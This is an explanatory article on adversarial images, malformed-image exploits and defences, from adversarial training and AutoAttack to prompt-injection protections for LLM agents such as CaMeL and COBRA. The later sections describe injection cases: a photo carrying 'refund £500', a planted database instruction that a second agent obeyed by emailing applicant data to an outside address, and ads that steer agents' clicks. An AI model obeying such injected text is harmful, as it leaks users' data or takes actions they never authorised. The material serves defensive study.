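Malformed images have a much clearer record of real attacks. In September 2023, Google fixed a flaw in its Chrome browser, CVE-2023-4863, and said that an exploit for it already existed in the wild. The bug was in the libwebp decoder, which many other programs also use.

WebP's lossless format uses Huffman codes, which represent frequent values with short strings of bits and rare values with longer ones. The file specifies the length of each code, and the decoder builds lookup tables from these lengths. libwebp reserved a fixed amount of memory for the tables, but a crafted file could specify lengths that produced tables too large to fit. The decoder then wrote past the end of that memory, much as OpenCV did with an oversized BMP palette.

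Apple's security team and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had reported the flaw. Days earlier, Citizen Lab had disclosed an attack on the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation in Washington. The attacker sent malicious images through iMessage, and the phone installed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, without the owner tapping anything. Apple listed the flaw under a separate number, CVE-2023-41064, so it wasn't obvious at first that other programs containing libwebp needed the same fix.

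In August 2025, Apple fixed another out-of-bounds write in its image-reading code and said that attackers might already have used it against specific people. No attacks using the vLLM flaw CVE-2026-22778 are publicly known.

A malformed image that exploits a software bug can give an attacker access to everything on a phone, whereas a computed perturbation usually produces one wrong label. This difference helps explain why attackers invest in malformed images.

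The record also differs because spyware is easier for investigators to find than adversarial images. Spyware leaves files, crash reports and network connections, but Citizen Lab still discovers it only on phones that somebody thinks to examine. An adversarial image leaves a plausible result and, if the program keeps the picture, a valid file, so the only trace at the car park gate might be a log entry for an ambulance.

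## Which defences make the model itself harder to fool?

The defence that has held up best is to train the network on adversarial images, which is called adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its goal as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over perturbations:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

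The inner maximum is the optimisation problem of an untargeted attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the altered pictures. With ε = 0, the formula describes training without a defence.

### One training step

Bartoldson and colleagues use ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A single step of their training works roughly like this:

1. The program takes 1,024 or 2,048 training pictures with their correct labels.
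2. It adds a random perturbation within the budget to each picture.
3. It runs ten steps of PGD, each 2/255 long.
4. It computes the loss for the altered pictures, still with the original labels.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower this loss, as in ordinary training.

The next training step needs new perturbations, because the old ones were computed for the old weights. Ten steps of 2 can move a colour value by 20, and the permitted range from −8 to +8 spans only 16, so the search can reach any permitted value from any starting point. It may still miss the worst perturbation, and the network then trains against a weaker one.

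The group's loss function, called TRADES, has a second part that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy:

loss on the unaltered picture + β · (difference between the softmax scores for the unaltered and the altered picture).

They set β to 5. A higher value favours robustness, and a lower one favours accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### Why robustness costs accuracy

A linear model shows where the accuracy goes. Take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a score w·x that should have the same sign as y. The worst perturbation lowers y · (w·x) by ε Σ|wᵢ|, so adversarial training has to make

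y · (w·x) − ε Σ|wᵢ|

large. Suppose a colour value leans towards the correct answer by μ on average. A positive weight w on it adds wμ to the average score and costs wε, so it pays only if μ is greater than ε.

With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, adversarial training gives no weight to a colour value that leans by 0.01, even though 10,000 such values could be very informative together. If each has a weight of 0.001, they add 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the score. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of only 0.001 × 0.2 × √10,000 = 0.02. That 0.1 is five times the noise, so an ordinary classifier could rely on these values and almost never be wrong. Ilyas and colleagues found such useful but fragile patterns in real pictures.

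In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured the loss for 186 defended networks by comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The last column includes only networks for which he found an ordinary version of exactly the same design.

| Pictures and budget | Defended networks | Average accuracy lost, in points | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
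| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 is an image collection like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. At the car park, an 8.5-point drop in accuracy would mean eight or nine more mistakes per hundred vehicles, all affecting honest drivers.

Bunzel also compares the defended networks with the best ordinary network on each collection and finds a gap of 17.9 points on ImageNet. That gap is a poor measure of how much adversarial training lowers performance, because the best ordinary network also differs in design and training data.

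The averages include many early networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network today classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, only about one point less than a smaller undefended network on the same list. But it took more computation to train, because it needed 300 million synthetic training pictures from an image generator, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack already takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Some methods need less. One of them, *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), achieved 44.8 per cent robust accuracy, about the same as the 44.0 per cent achieved by the Mądry group's original method with the same network design.

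### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training when they appeared but failed soon afterwards. For example, a program might round each colour value to one of 16 levels before the network receives the picture. A tiny change to a colour value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. If PGD starts at the original picture, it stays there, and a researcher who tests the defence this way would find it almost perfect.

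This is another case of gradient masking. Pictures that the network misclassifies still exist, and an attacker can find them with a substitute model or the Square Attack.

An attacker can also repair the gradient. Rounding changes each colour value only slightly, so the attacker computes the scores with the rounding in place, then leaves it out when working backwards to the pixels:

```
forward:   logits = network(round16(x))
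backward:  treat round16(x) as if it were x
```

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this technique, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in 2018. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) recounts that they identified three types of what they called obfuscated gradients. A defence may contain a step without a usable derivative, like the rounding, process each picture with random changes, so that the gradient differs every time, or run such a long calculation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Against random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, as in Expectation Over Transformation (EOT).

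BPDA doesn't defeat every defence. The same 2023 paper tested it on three defences against patches. The accuracy of DW dropped sharply, while that of LGS fell by about seven percentage points. The paper's own defence held up best, but designers rarely attack their own defences as hard as others would.

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes one against a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. The researchers combined BPDA for the reconstruction with averaging over the random deletions, and reduced the accuracy to 15 per cent. To find out why it did not fall further, they attacked the network without the reconstruction step, and found that training on reconstructed pictures had made the network itself a little more robust. The defence did help, but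 much less than it had appeared to.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports that defences thought to be robust repeatedly turned out to depend on gradient masking. Designers had usually tested their defences with standard attacks, which were not built to get around them.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take an expert days or weeks, and two experts may do them differently. In 2020 Croce and Hein therefore put together AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no adjustment. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, the four are:

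- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step length and uses the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD-DLR, the same search with a loss based on differences between logits, which helps when softmax scores are too flat to follow;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- the Square Attack.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The resulting accuracy is an upper limit, since a fifth attack might succeed where these four failed. *Auto-ART* reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended networks and found that most of the published figures were over ten percentage points too high.

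RobustBench is a public ranking based on AutoAttack. It generally includes only networks that have usable gradients, use no randomness and don't run a search while classifying, because AutoAttack is less reliable on the others. It also accepts results from stronger attacks and ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

The 2 April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking contains 98 defended networks. Four of them, all based on published methods, have a robust accuracy of 1.35 per cent or less, barely above the 0 per cent of an undefended network. A fifth, which uses an unusual layer called k-winners-take-all, scored 18.5 per cent under AutoAttack and 7.4 per cent after a longer search. Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44.0 per cent. Their own PGD test gave 45.8 per cent for the network in their paper, so the original figure was nearly right.

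### A record that did not last

AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy, as a recent case shows. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operation that researchers can add to a network after adversarial training. The operation replaces a feature's value with the feature's average if the two are close, on the theory that small deviations help attackers more than they help the network. Adding it raised the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, a new record.

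But the operation flattens the network's response near each average, leaving no gradient there. When testers used BPDA to get around this, the figure fell to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the score of the network without MeanSparse. The gain also disappeared for another CIFAR-10 network, which scored 71.07 per cent without MeanSparse, 72.08 per cent with it under AutoAttack, and 68.94 per cent with it under BPDA. It disappeared on CIFAR-100 too, where RobustBench lists 42.66 per cent without MeanSparse and 42.25 per cent with it.

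| Pictures and budget | Network | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | Strongest attack listed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best, from Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | the same with *MeanSparse* | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no defence | 94.78% | 0% | 0% | April 2026 |
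| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | best | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% | April 2026 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | best, with *MeanSparse* | 78.80% | 62.12% | – | July 2026 |

The ImageNet figure comes from Bunzel, who gives only AutoAttack results. The figure deserves some suspicion because it also depends on MeanSparse. The previous ImageNet record was 59.56 per cent, and the true best may be closer to that. The ImageNet attacks have only half the budget of the CIFAR attacks, so the two figures do not show that large photographs are almost as easy to defend as small ones.

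Robust accuracy counts any wrong label as a successful attack, so the minivan driver, who needs the label "ambulance", would succeed less often. But a driver who can try again with another photograph needs only one success, and an attacker with full knowledge of the best ImageNet network can make it mislabel roughly one in five of the pictures it would otherwise classify correctly.

### More computation, more data and ambiguous pictures

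Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far adversarial training could get with more resources. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E remains however large both become. The group also let B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures were, since training on poor ones raised both.

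The formula suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. The group used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of that size on more data, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69 to 71.59 per cent. Their largest network then set the record of 73.71 per cent.

The formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the group estimates would keep 25,000 modern graphics processors busy for about 3,000 years. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the curve by a factor of almost a billion, and a small error in the fitted exponents would change the estimate enormously. The conclusion that scaling alone is impractical is much more reliable than the predicted accuracy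 limit or operation count.

To find out why the curve levels off, the group looked at the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had altered so that their best network misclassified them. Three people and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify these pictures. The group called a picture valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had made, say, a horse look like another animal. The other invalid pictures no longer showed anything clearly.

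Assuming people would label all the remaining test pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted limit. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. So a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, and no classifier should be expected to reach 100 per cent.

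The human test is weak evidence for the exact limit. All three people tested belonged to the research team. They correctly labelled about 64 per cent of the altered pictures, and their accuracy on the unaltered versions was 25 per cent higher, so they mislabelled at least a tenth of the unaltered pictures too. Some of the "invalid" pictures were probably ambiguous before they were altered. The two figures near 90 per cent may agree partly by luck.

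Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) later tested a much wider range of networks in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. The 36 vision models had training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. On average, ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 per cent, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4 per cent. If each tenfold increase in data has the same effect, going from the smallest dataset to the largest helps about as much as making the model ten times as large. Some models trained on carefully selected pictures, such as DINOv2, resisted attacks better than models trained on far more pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data, the design of the network and the training goal matter more than size.

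### A guarantee from random noise

All the figures so far depend on which attacks people have tried. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a budget, including attacks nobody has invented. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of every copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common label.

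Suppose the network labels a noisy copy of picture x "minivan" with probability p. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. To find out how far p can fall, compare how likely a particular noisy picture z is after the move and before it:

(density at z after the move) / (density at z before it) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The pictures that the network labels "minivan" could form a region of any shape, so the proof assumes the worst one. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the probability falls most for a fixed p if the region consists of the points where the ratio is smallest. These are all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

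Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For the region to have probability p before the move, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The move brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, or past it, and the probability of "minivan" becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

"Minivan" keeps a majority as long as this is above one half, which is the case if

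‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the guaranteed radius is 0.64. No perturbation with a smaller L2 norm can change the label.

The radius of 0.64 is small for a large picture. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over 150,528 colour values, each can change by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is less than half of one step on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12, and a patch that changes 7,500 values by 0.5 has a norm of about 43, so both are far outside the guarantee. Guaranteeing a radius of 12 at p = 0.9 would require σ of about 9.5, and noise more than nine times as strong as the full range from black to white would make the picture unrecognisable.

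The program can also only estimate p. If it labels all of 100 noisy copies "minivan", this shows with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If it labels all of 1,000 copies "minivan", the radius is 1.23, but each picture then takes a thousand times as much computation. That may be acceptable at a gate but hardly for a website that receives millions of uploads.

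Other methods prove robustness without adding noise, by calculating how far each layer's output can move. The CIFAR-10 ranking includes one such network, published in 2020. For 32.24 per cent of all test pictures, there is a proof that no perturbation within the L∞ budget of 8/255 changes the network's correct answer. The network classified 32.64 per cent correctly under AutoAttack, so the proof covers almost all the pictures that withstood the attack. But the network classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best network without a proof classifies 73.71 per cent correctly even under attack. An operator would choose the network with the proof only if unknown attacks worried them more than everyday mistakes.

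### Detecting adversarial images

A program could try to recognise and reject an adversarial image instead of trying to label it correctly. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed three ways to do this.

The first detector uses principal components, which are patterns computed from ordinary pictures and ranked by how much the pictures vary along them. The highest-ranked patterns are broad areas of light and dark. The lowest-ranked ones hardly occur in ordinary pictures, but adversarial perturbations contain a good deal of them. The detector divides a picture's value for each component by that component's usual variation, then measures how widely the values for the low-ranked components are spread.

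The detector's score is the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. It scored 100 per cent for FGSM images on all three picture collections. For adversarial images made in many small steps, it scored 100 per cent on MNIST digits and 92 to 93 per cent on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet.

The second detector looked for unusual softmax scores. The third reconstructed the picture using the logits and measured the reconstruction error, and it scored 96.2 per cent on MNIST.

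An adaptive attacker adds the detector to the optimisation problem and looks for a picture that gets the wrong label and also looks normal to the detector:

minimise L(θ, x + δ, t) + λ · (suspicion score of x + δ).

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a version of this on their own detectors. When the altered pictures had to produce ordinary softmax scores, the attack still succeeded for 63 to 83 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures, though the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose from 0.43 to between 1.08 and 2.82. The attack did worse against the principal-component detector, failing for every digit they tried and for 92 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The digits are easy to defend, probably because the corners of an MNIST picture are nearly always black, so any change there stands out.

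They warned that later attacks might completely bypass each detector, and recommended combining several so that the attacker has to make larger and more visible changes. Their tests support only this limited claim. Failure to find a successful attack may only mean that the search was poor, as the history of gradient masking shows, and Machado and colleagues report that many countermeasures have proved ineffective against adaptive attackers.

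False alarms are a problem even without an adaptive attacker. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary pictures. Out of a million uploads, the detector flags 90 adversarial pictures and about 50,000 ordinary ones. Fewer than one alarm in 500 is genuine, so the staff who check them will soon stop looking carefully.

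### Letting a language model build the attack

If language models could write adaptive attacks, researchers could test every new defence properly before publishing it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well models can break defences against adversarial images on their own, a task security researchers regularly do. Some of the defences are simplified versions, like homework exercises, and others are the real code of published defences.

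The group's own agent broke 75 per cent of the exercises but only 13 per cent of the real defences. A stronger language model broke 54 per cent of the exercises and 21 per cent of the real defences. Success on tidy exercises is therefore a poor guide to success on real code. The figures date from March 2025, which is long ago for language models, so they are better treated as a starting point than as a limit on what such systems can do.

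Even a modest success rate is useful to researchers, because one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. In an early version of its website, RobustBench said it used a standard test because adaptive attacks are "very time-consuming and cannot be standardized". Automating these attacks would solve at least the time problem. It would also help real attackers, who now need an expert to break an unusual defence.

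### Has progress stalled?

Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM that progress had flattened, with no significant breakthroughs in the last five years. He said this was partly because models that sort their input into classes are very sensitive to noise.

The CIFAR-10 record largely supports his view. The best robust accuracy rose about 22 points in roughly three years, from 44.0 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' network to 65.9 per cent in October 2020. It rose another eight points over the next four years, to 73.7 per cent, and had not risen further by April 2026. The last gains came mostly from more synthetic data and better use of computation, and the training step is still the one that Mądry and colleagues described, with refinements. Progress since 2024 may not have stopped as completely as the record suggests, because Bunzel found no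 network newer than 2024 on RobustBench, and researchers may have stopped submitting them.

The evidence for progress is better on ImageNet. In Bunzel's figures, defended networks published in 2019 classified 62.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly on average, and those published in 2024 classified 77.4 per cent. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a network with a billion weights, trained on a billion pictures. To limit the computation needed, its designers used a light form of adversarial training for most of the work and an intensive one at the end. They report a robust accuracy of 71.0 per cent under AutoAttack against L∞ perturbations, well above the best ImageNet entry in Bunzel's list. They also report gains of about 14 and 13 points over earlier networks of this type against L2 and L1 perturbations, which the training had not covered.

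Both sides can be right, because large networks have become more robust through more data and computation, while Robey was speaking of new ideas. His own recent work offers a new idea with a modest effect. During standard adversarial training, robustness often rises and then falls, which researchers call robust overfitting. In the standard method, the attack maximises the same loss that the training minimises. Robey and colleagues gave the attack and the training different goals, and the decline disappeared. The resulting networks were about as robust as those from the standard method.

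Robey expects adversarial training to be harder for generative models, including the vision-language models that chatbots use. They are larger, so the training adds more computation, and often only certain companies have the necessary hardware. They also have so many uses that it is hard to say in advance which outputs count as mistakes.

The standard rankings may also overstate progress for operators, since attackers can ignore the rankings' limits on how much an image can be changed. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below the level of random guessing.

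## How can software be built so that a wrong answer does little harm?

An operator who can't make the model robust can still limit the harm a wrong answer does. At the car park, the operator would rewrite the gate's program to treat both the picture file and the model's output as untrusted input.

### Opening the file

The easiest change is to accept fewer kinds of file. The gate's camera sends only JPEG pictures of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, so the program can reject any other format or size, and any file above, say, 5 megabytes, before decoding it. This stops overflows that rely on an enormous width, files with an excessive number of frames, and attacks on decoders the gate doesn't need. A short list of permitted formats would have blocked the JPEG2000 video in the vLLM attack described earlier, but a size limit would not have. Bugs in the JPEG decoder remain, and a public website usually has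 to accept more formats than a gate.

The program can also run the decoder in a separate process with almost no rights:

```
pixels = run_isolated(decode_jpeg, file, seconds=1, megabytes=100)
if pixels.shape != (1080, 1920, 3): reject()
```

The operating system denies this process access to the network, other files and the barrier, and ends the process if it exceeds its time or memory limit. An attacker who takes over the process can't change the table of actions, because the table is in the main program's memory. But the attacker still controls the pixels that the process returns, and can make them show an ambulance. The process should exit after each picture so that one malformed image can't also falsify the pictures of later drivers.

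Isolation makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out, as browsers and phones show. Chrome decodes the pictures on web pages in restricted processes, so an attacker who exploits a decoder usually needs another bug to reach the rest of the computer. Since 2020, iPhones have unpacked incoming messages in an isolated process called BlastDoor. In 2021 NSO Group's spyware got around it with a PDF disguised as a GIF, which the phone decoded outside BlastDoor. Apple then moved that step into BlastDoor, but the WebP attack of 2023 succeeded even with BlastDoor in place.

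A decoder written in a memory-safe language such as Rust checks that its writes stay within bounds, so an overlong palette causes an error instead of overwriting other data. Chrome now has a PNG decoder written in Rust. Writing the gate's program in Python is not enough, because Python's usual image libraries call decoders written in C. Memory safety doesn't prevent crashes, or bugs that turn a valid file into the wrong picture.

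Error messages should state only that the picture was invalid, and the details should go into a log. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), the address in vLLM's message was a roughly known distance, about 10.33 gigabytes, from a standard library in memory, so an attacker needed few guesses to locate the library. Removing the address from the message closes this leak but doesn't fix the overflow, and an attacker may find another leak.

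The operator also needs a list of the libraries inside each installed package, such as the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV, and has to update them. Updates remove only known bugs, so isolation is still worthwhile on a fully updated computer.

### Checking what the model returns

The gate's loop now looks like this:

```
for box in detect_vehicles(pixels, max_boxes=8):
    box = clip(box, width=1920, height=1080)
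    if too_small(box): continue
    crop = pixels[box.top:box.bottom, box.left:box.right]
    index = argmax(classify(crop))
    action = actions.get(index, "stay shut")
    plate = read_plate(crop)
    if not is_plate(plate): call_attendant(); continue
    paid = query("SELECT paid FROM cars WHERE plate = ?", plate)
    if action == "open" or paid: open_gate()
```

`actions` lists the permitted class indices, and the gate stays shut for any other index, including 1000 and −1. The question mark in the query is a placeholder that keeps the plate separate from the command.

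| Check | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| At most 8 boxes | overfull lists, thousands of plate readings | false boxes that crowd out a real vehicle |
| Boxes clipped to the picture | reads outside the picture | a box around the wrong vehicle |
| Closed list of indices | reads and writes outside the table | a listed index for the wrong class |
| Pattern for plates | SQL, overlong text | another driver's number |
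| Placeholder in the query | SQL injection | another driver's number |

The detector also needs a limit on the number of candidate boxes before it removes duplicates, since that step can become slow. A time limit for the whole loop catches delays that the programmer didn't foresee. If the time limit expires, the gate should stay shut and call the attendant. An attacker can still cause a queue by deliberately triggering the time limit.

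These checks protect only the places where the programmer remembered to put them. A tag or plate may sit in a database for months before another program uses it. To guard against this, the program can store each value's origin with it:

```
plate = Value("AB12CDE", source="picture")
```

Anything the program computes from `plate` keeps the same mark, and the database function rejects any command text that carries it. This stops hostile content even where a check is missing. It doesn't protect `open_gate()`, which takes no arguments and so never receives a marked value. The picture still determines whether the program calls `open_gate()`, through the condition in the line above. The program could track conditions as well, but if it blocked every decision based on a picture, the gate would never open for an ambulance.

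### A second signal for costly actions

The minivan that the classifier labels "ambulance" passes all of these checks, because they test only the form of an output and not whether it is correct. The label's index is on the list, the box is inside the picture and the plate is genuine.

The program therefore needs a second signal that the same picture can't influence, such as a transponder in the ambulance or a message from the emergency dispatcher. Suppose an attacker can fool the classifier in 80 per cent of attempts and fake the transponder signal in 1 per cent. If the two are independent, the attacker beats both in 0.8 per cent of attempts. A second classifier on the same camera gives much less protection. If half the pictures that fool the first also fool the second, the attack still works in 40 per cent of attempts.

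A second signal can fail for honest users too, and delaying an ambulance is far worse than losing a parking fee. The software could open the gate at once for anything labelled "ambulance" and bill the owner later if no dispatcher confirms the visit. A wrong label then costs the operator little, because the software waits for that confirmation before deciding whether to charge. This approach works only for actions that somebody can undo.

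### Keeping a photograph from choosing the tool call

The same problem is harder to solve in the car park's complaints assistant, because its model can write any tool call. Suppose a trusted request comes from an employee who asks it to process a complaint, and the only untrusted input is the driver's photograph.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted data, that data must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The table applies these designs to the car park.

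| Design | How it works | What the photograph can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | nothing, if the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | the model fixes the list of tool calls before reading the photograph | change the plate or amount in a call |
| Map-reduce | a model without tools reads each photograph and returns, say, yes or no | make that one answer wrong |
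| Dual model | a planning model uses tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads the photograph | change values the planner handles without seeing them |
| Code, then execute | the planner writes a whole program in advance | change values, or select an existing branch |
| Context minimisation | the program deletes text it no longer needs before the next step | influence the steps before the deletion |

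Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend agents built for one application. They also recommend asking users to confirm sensitive actions, but warn that tired users approve unsafe ones.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows the fifth design. For the complaint, the planner might write this program without seeing the photograph:

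```
ticket = quarantined_model("Read the plate", photo)
payments = look_up_payments(ticket.plate)
if count(payments) == 2:
    refund(ticket.plate, payments[1].amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program, records which values depend on the photograph, and can check each tool call against a policy before running it. A policy might require the refund to go to the card used for the payment. If the photograph contains the words "refund £500", they have no effect, because the amount comes from the payment records and the text can't add a line to the program. But if the photograph makes the quarantined model misread the plate, the program looks up the wrong driver.

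### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Most tests in the table use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with attacks hidden in the data. The tests by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also use MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo split among several agents, and AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. The original CaMeL result comes from a summary in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), and the two reruns come from *SecureClaw* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

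| Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, original result | – | 77%, compared with 84% undefended | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* |
| AgentDojo, rerun | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | *SecureClaw* |
| AgentDojo, banking only, policies on | – | 37.5%, about half the rate with policies off | *The LLMbda Calculus* |
| MultiAgentDojo | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% undefended | – | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
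| AssetOpsBench | – | 21.6 points fewer than undefended | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in these benchmarks, but how much it lowers task scores varies widely. Both reruns come from papers that propose a competing system, so the researchers had less reason to make CaMeL perform well. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. The loss is smaller with stronger models, averaging 13.4 points on AssetOpsBench for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

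The newest models also gain less from CaMeL on these attacks. Without it, the attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases with GPT-4.1 but never with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 could still benefit from CaMeL, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. These attacks were not adapted to GPT-5.5, and the expert attacks described earlier did succeed against it.

The guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an agent to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent didn't act on this instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to that address. Every attack that still succeeded on MultiAgentDojo worked this way. The researchers stopped them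 all by passing data separately from requests, which lowered the score on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

Error messages are another weak point because they may depend on untrusted data. If CaMeL's program fails, the planner receives the error message and tries again. *The LLMbda Calculus* objects that each new attempt starts with no record of this possible dependence. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

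### Branches that an attacker can choose

An agent that operates a computer through screenshots is harder to protect, because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write one long program with alternatives for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

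An attacker can try to choose which path the agent takes at each branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a web advertisement can imitate a cookie notice so that the agent clicks it while trying to close the notice. They tested two ways of adding a second check. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, but an attacker can put the fake notice in the code as well. The other asked a different model to check the first one's answer, but they made a perturbation that led the first model to give a false answer plausible enough that the second could accept it.

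*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, COBRA, that fixes the websites, tools and values each branch may use before the agent sees any page. COBRA then checks outgoing requests, because it can't tell from a click alone whether the click opens a tab or transfers money. Branch steering worked in 89.5 per cent of tests against a plain dual-model agent and in none of the 199 tests against COBRA. COBRA kept 97 per cent of the plain agent's performance on harmless tasks.

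The finding of no successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point. The minivan that passes for an ambulance would not count. The result shows that COBRA enforces its limits, but not how much damage an attacker can do within them.

### Testing the program and its libraries

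Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, since nearly every picture runs the same code. The code after the network is much easier to test. A programmer can replace the classifier with a stand-in that returns each of its 1,001 possible indices in turn, and the plate reader with one that returns SQL, empty text or 10,000 letters. Another stand-in can return 300 boxes, some outside the picture. These tests find the missing table row in seconds, and nobody has to compute an adversarial image.

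Coverage-guided fuzzing does help find bugs in the libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, 2025) describes FlashFuzz, a tool used to test 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions with generated programs. FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs, and developers had fixed eight of them.

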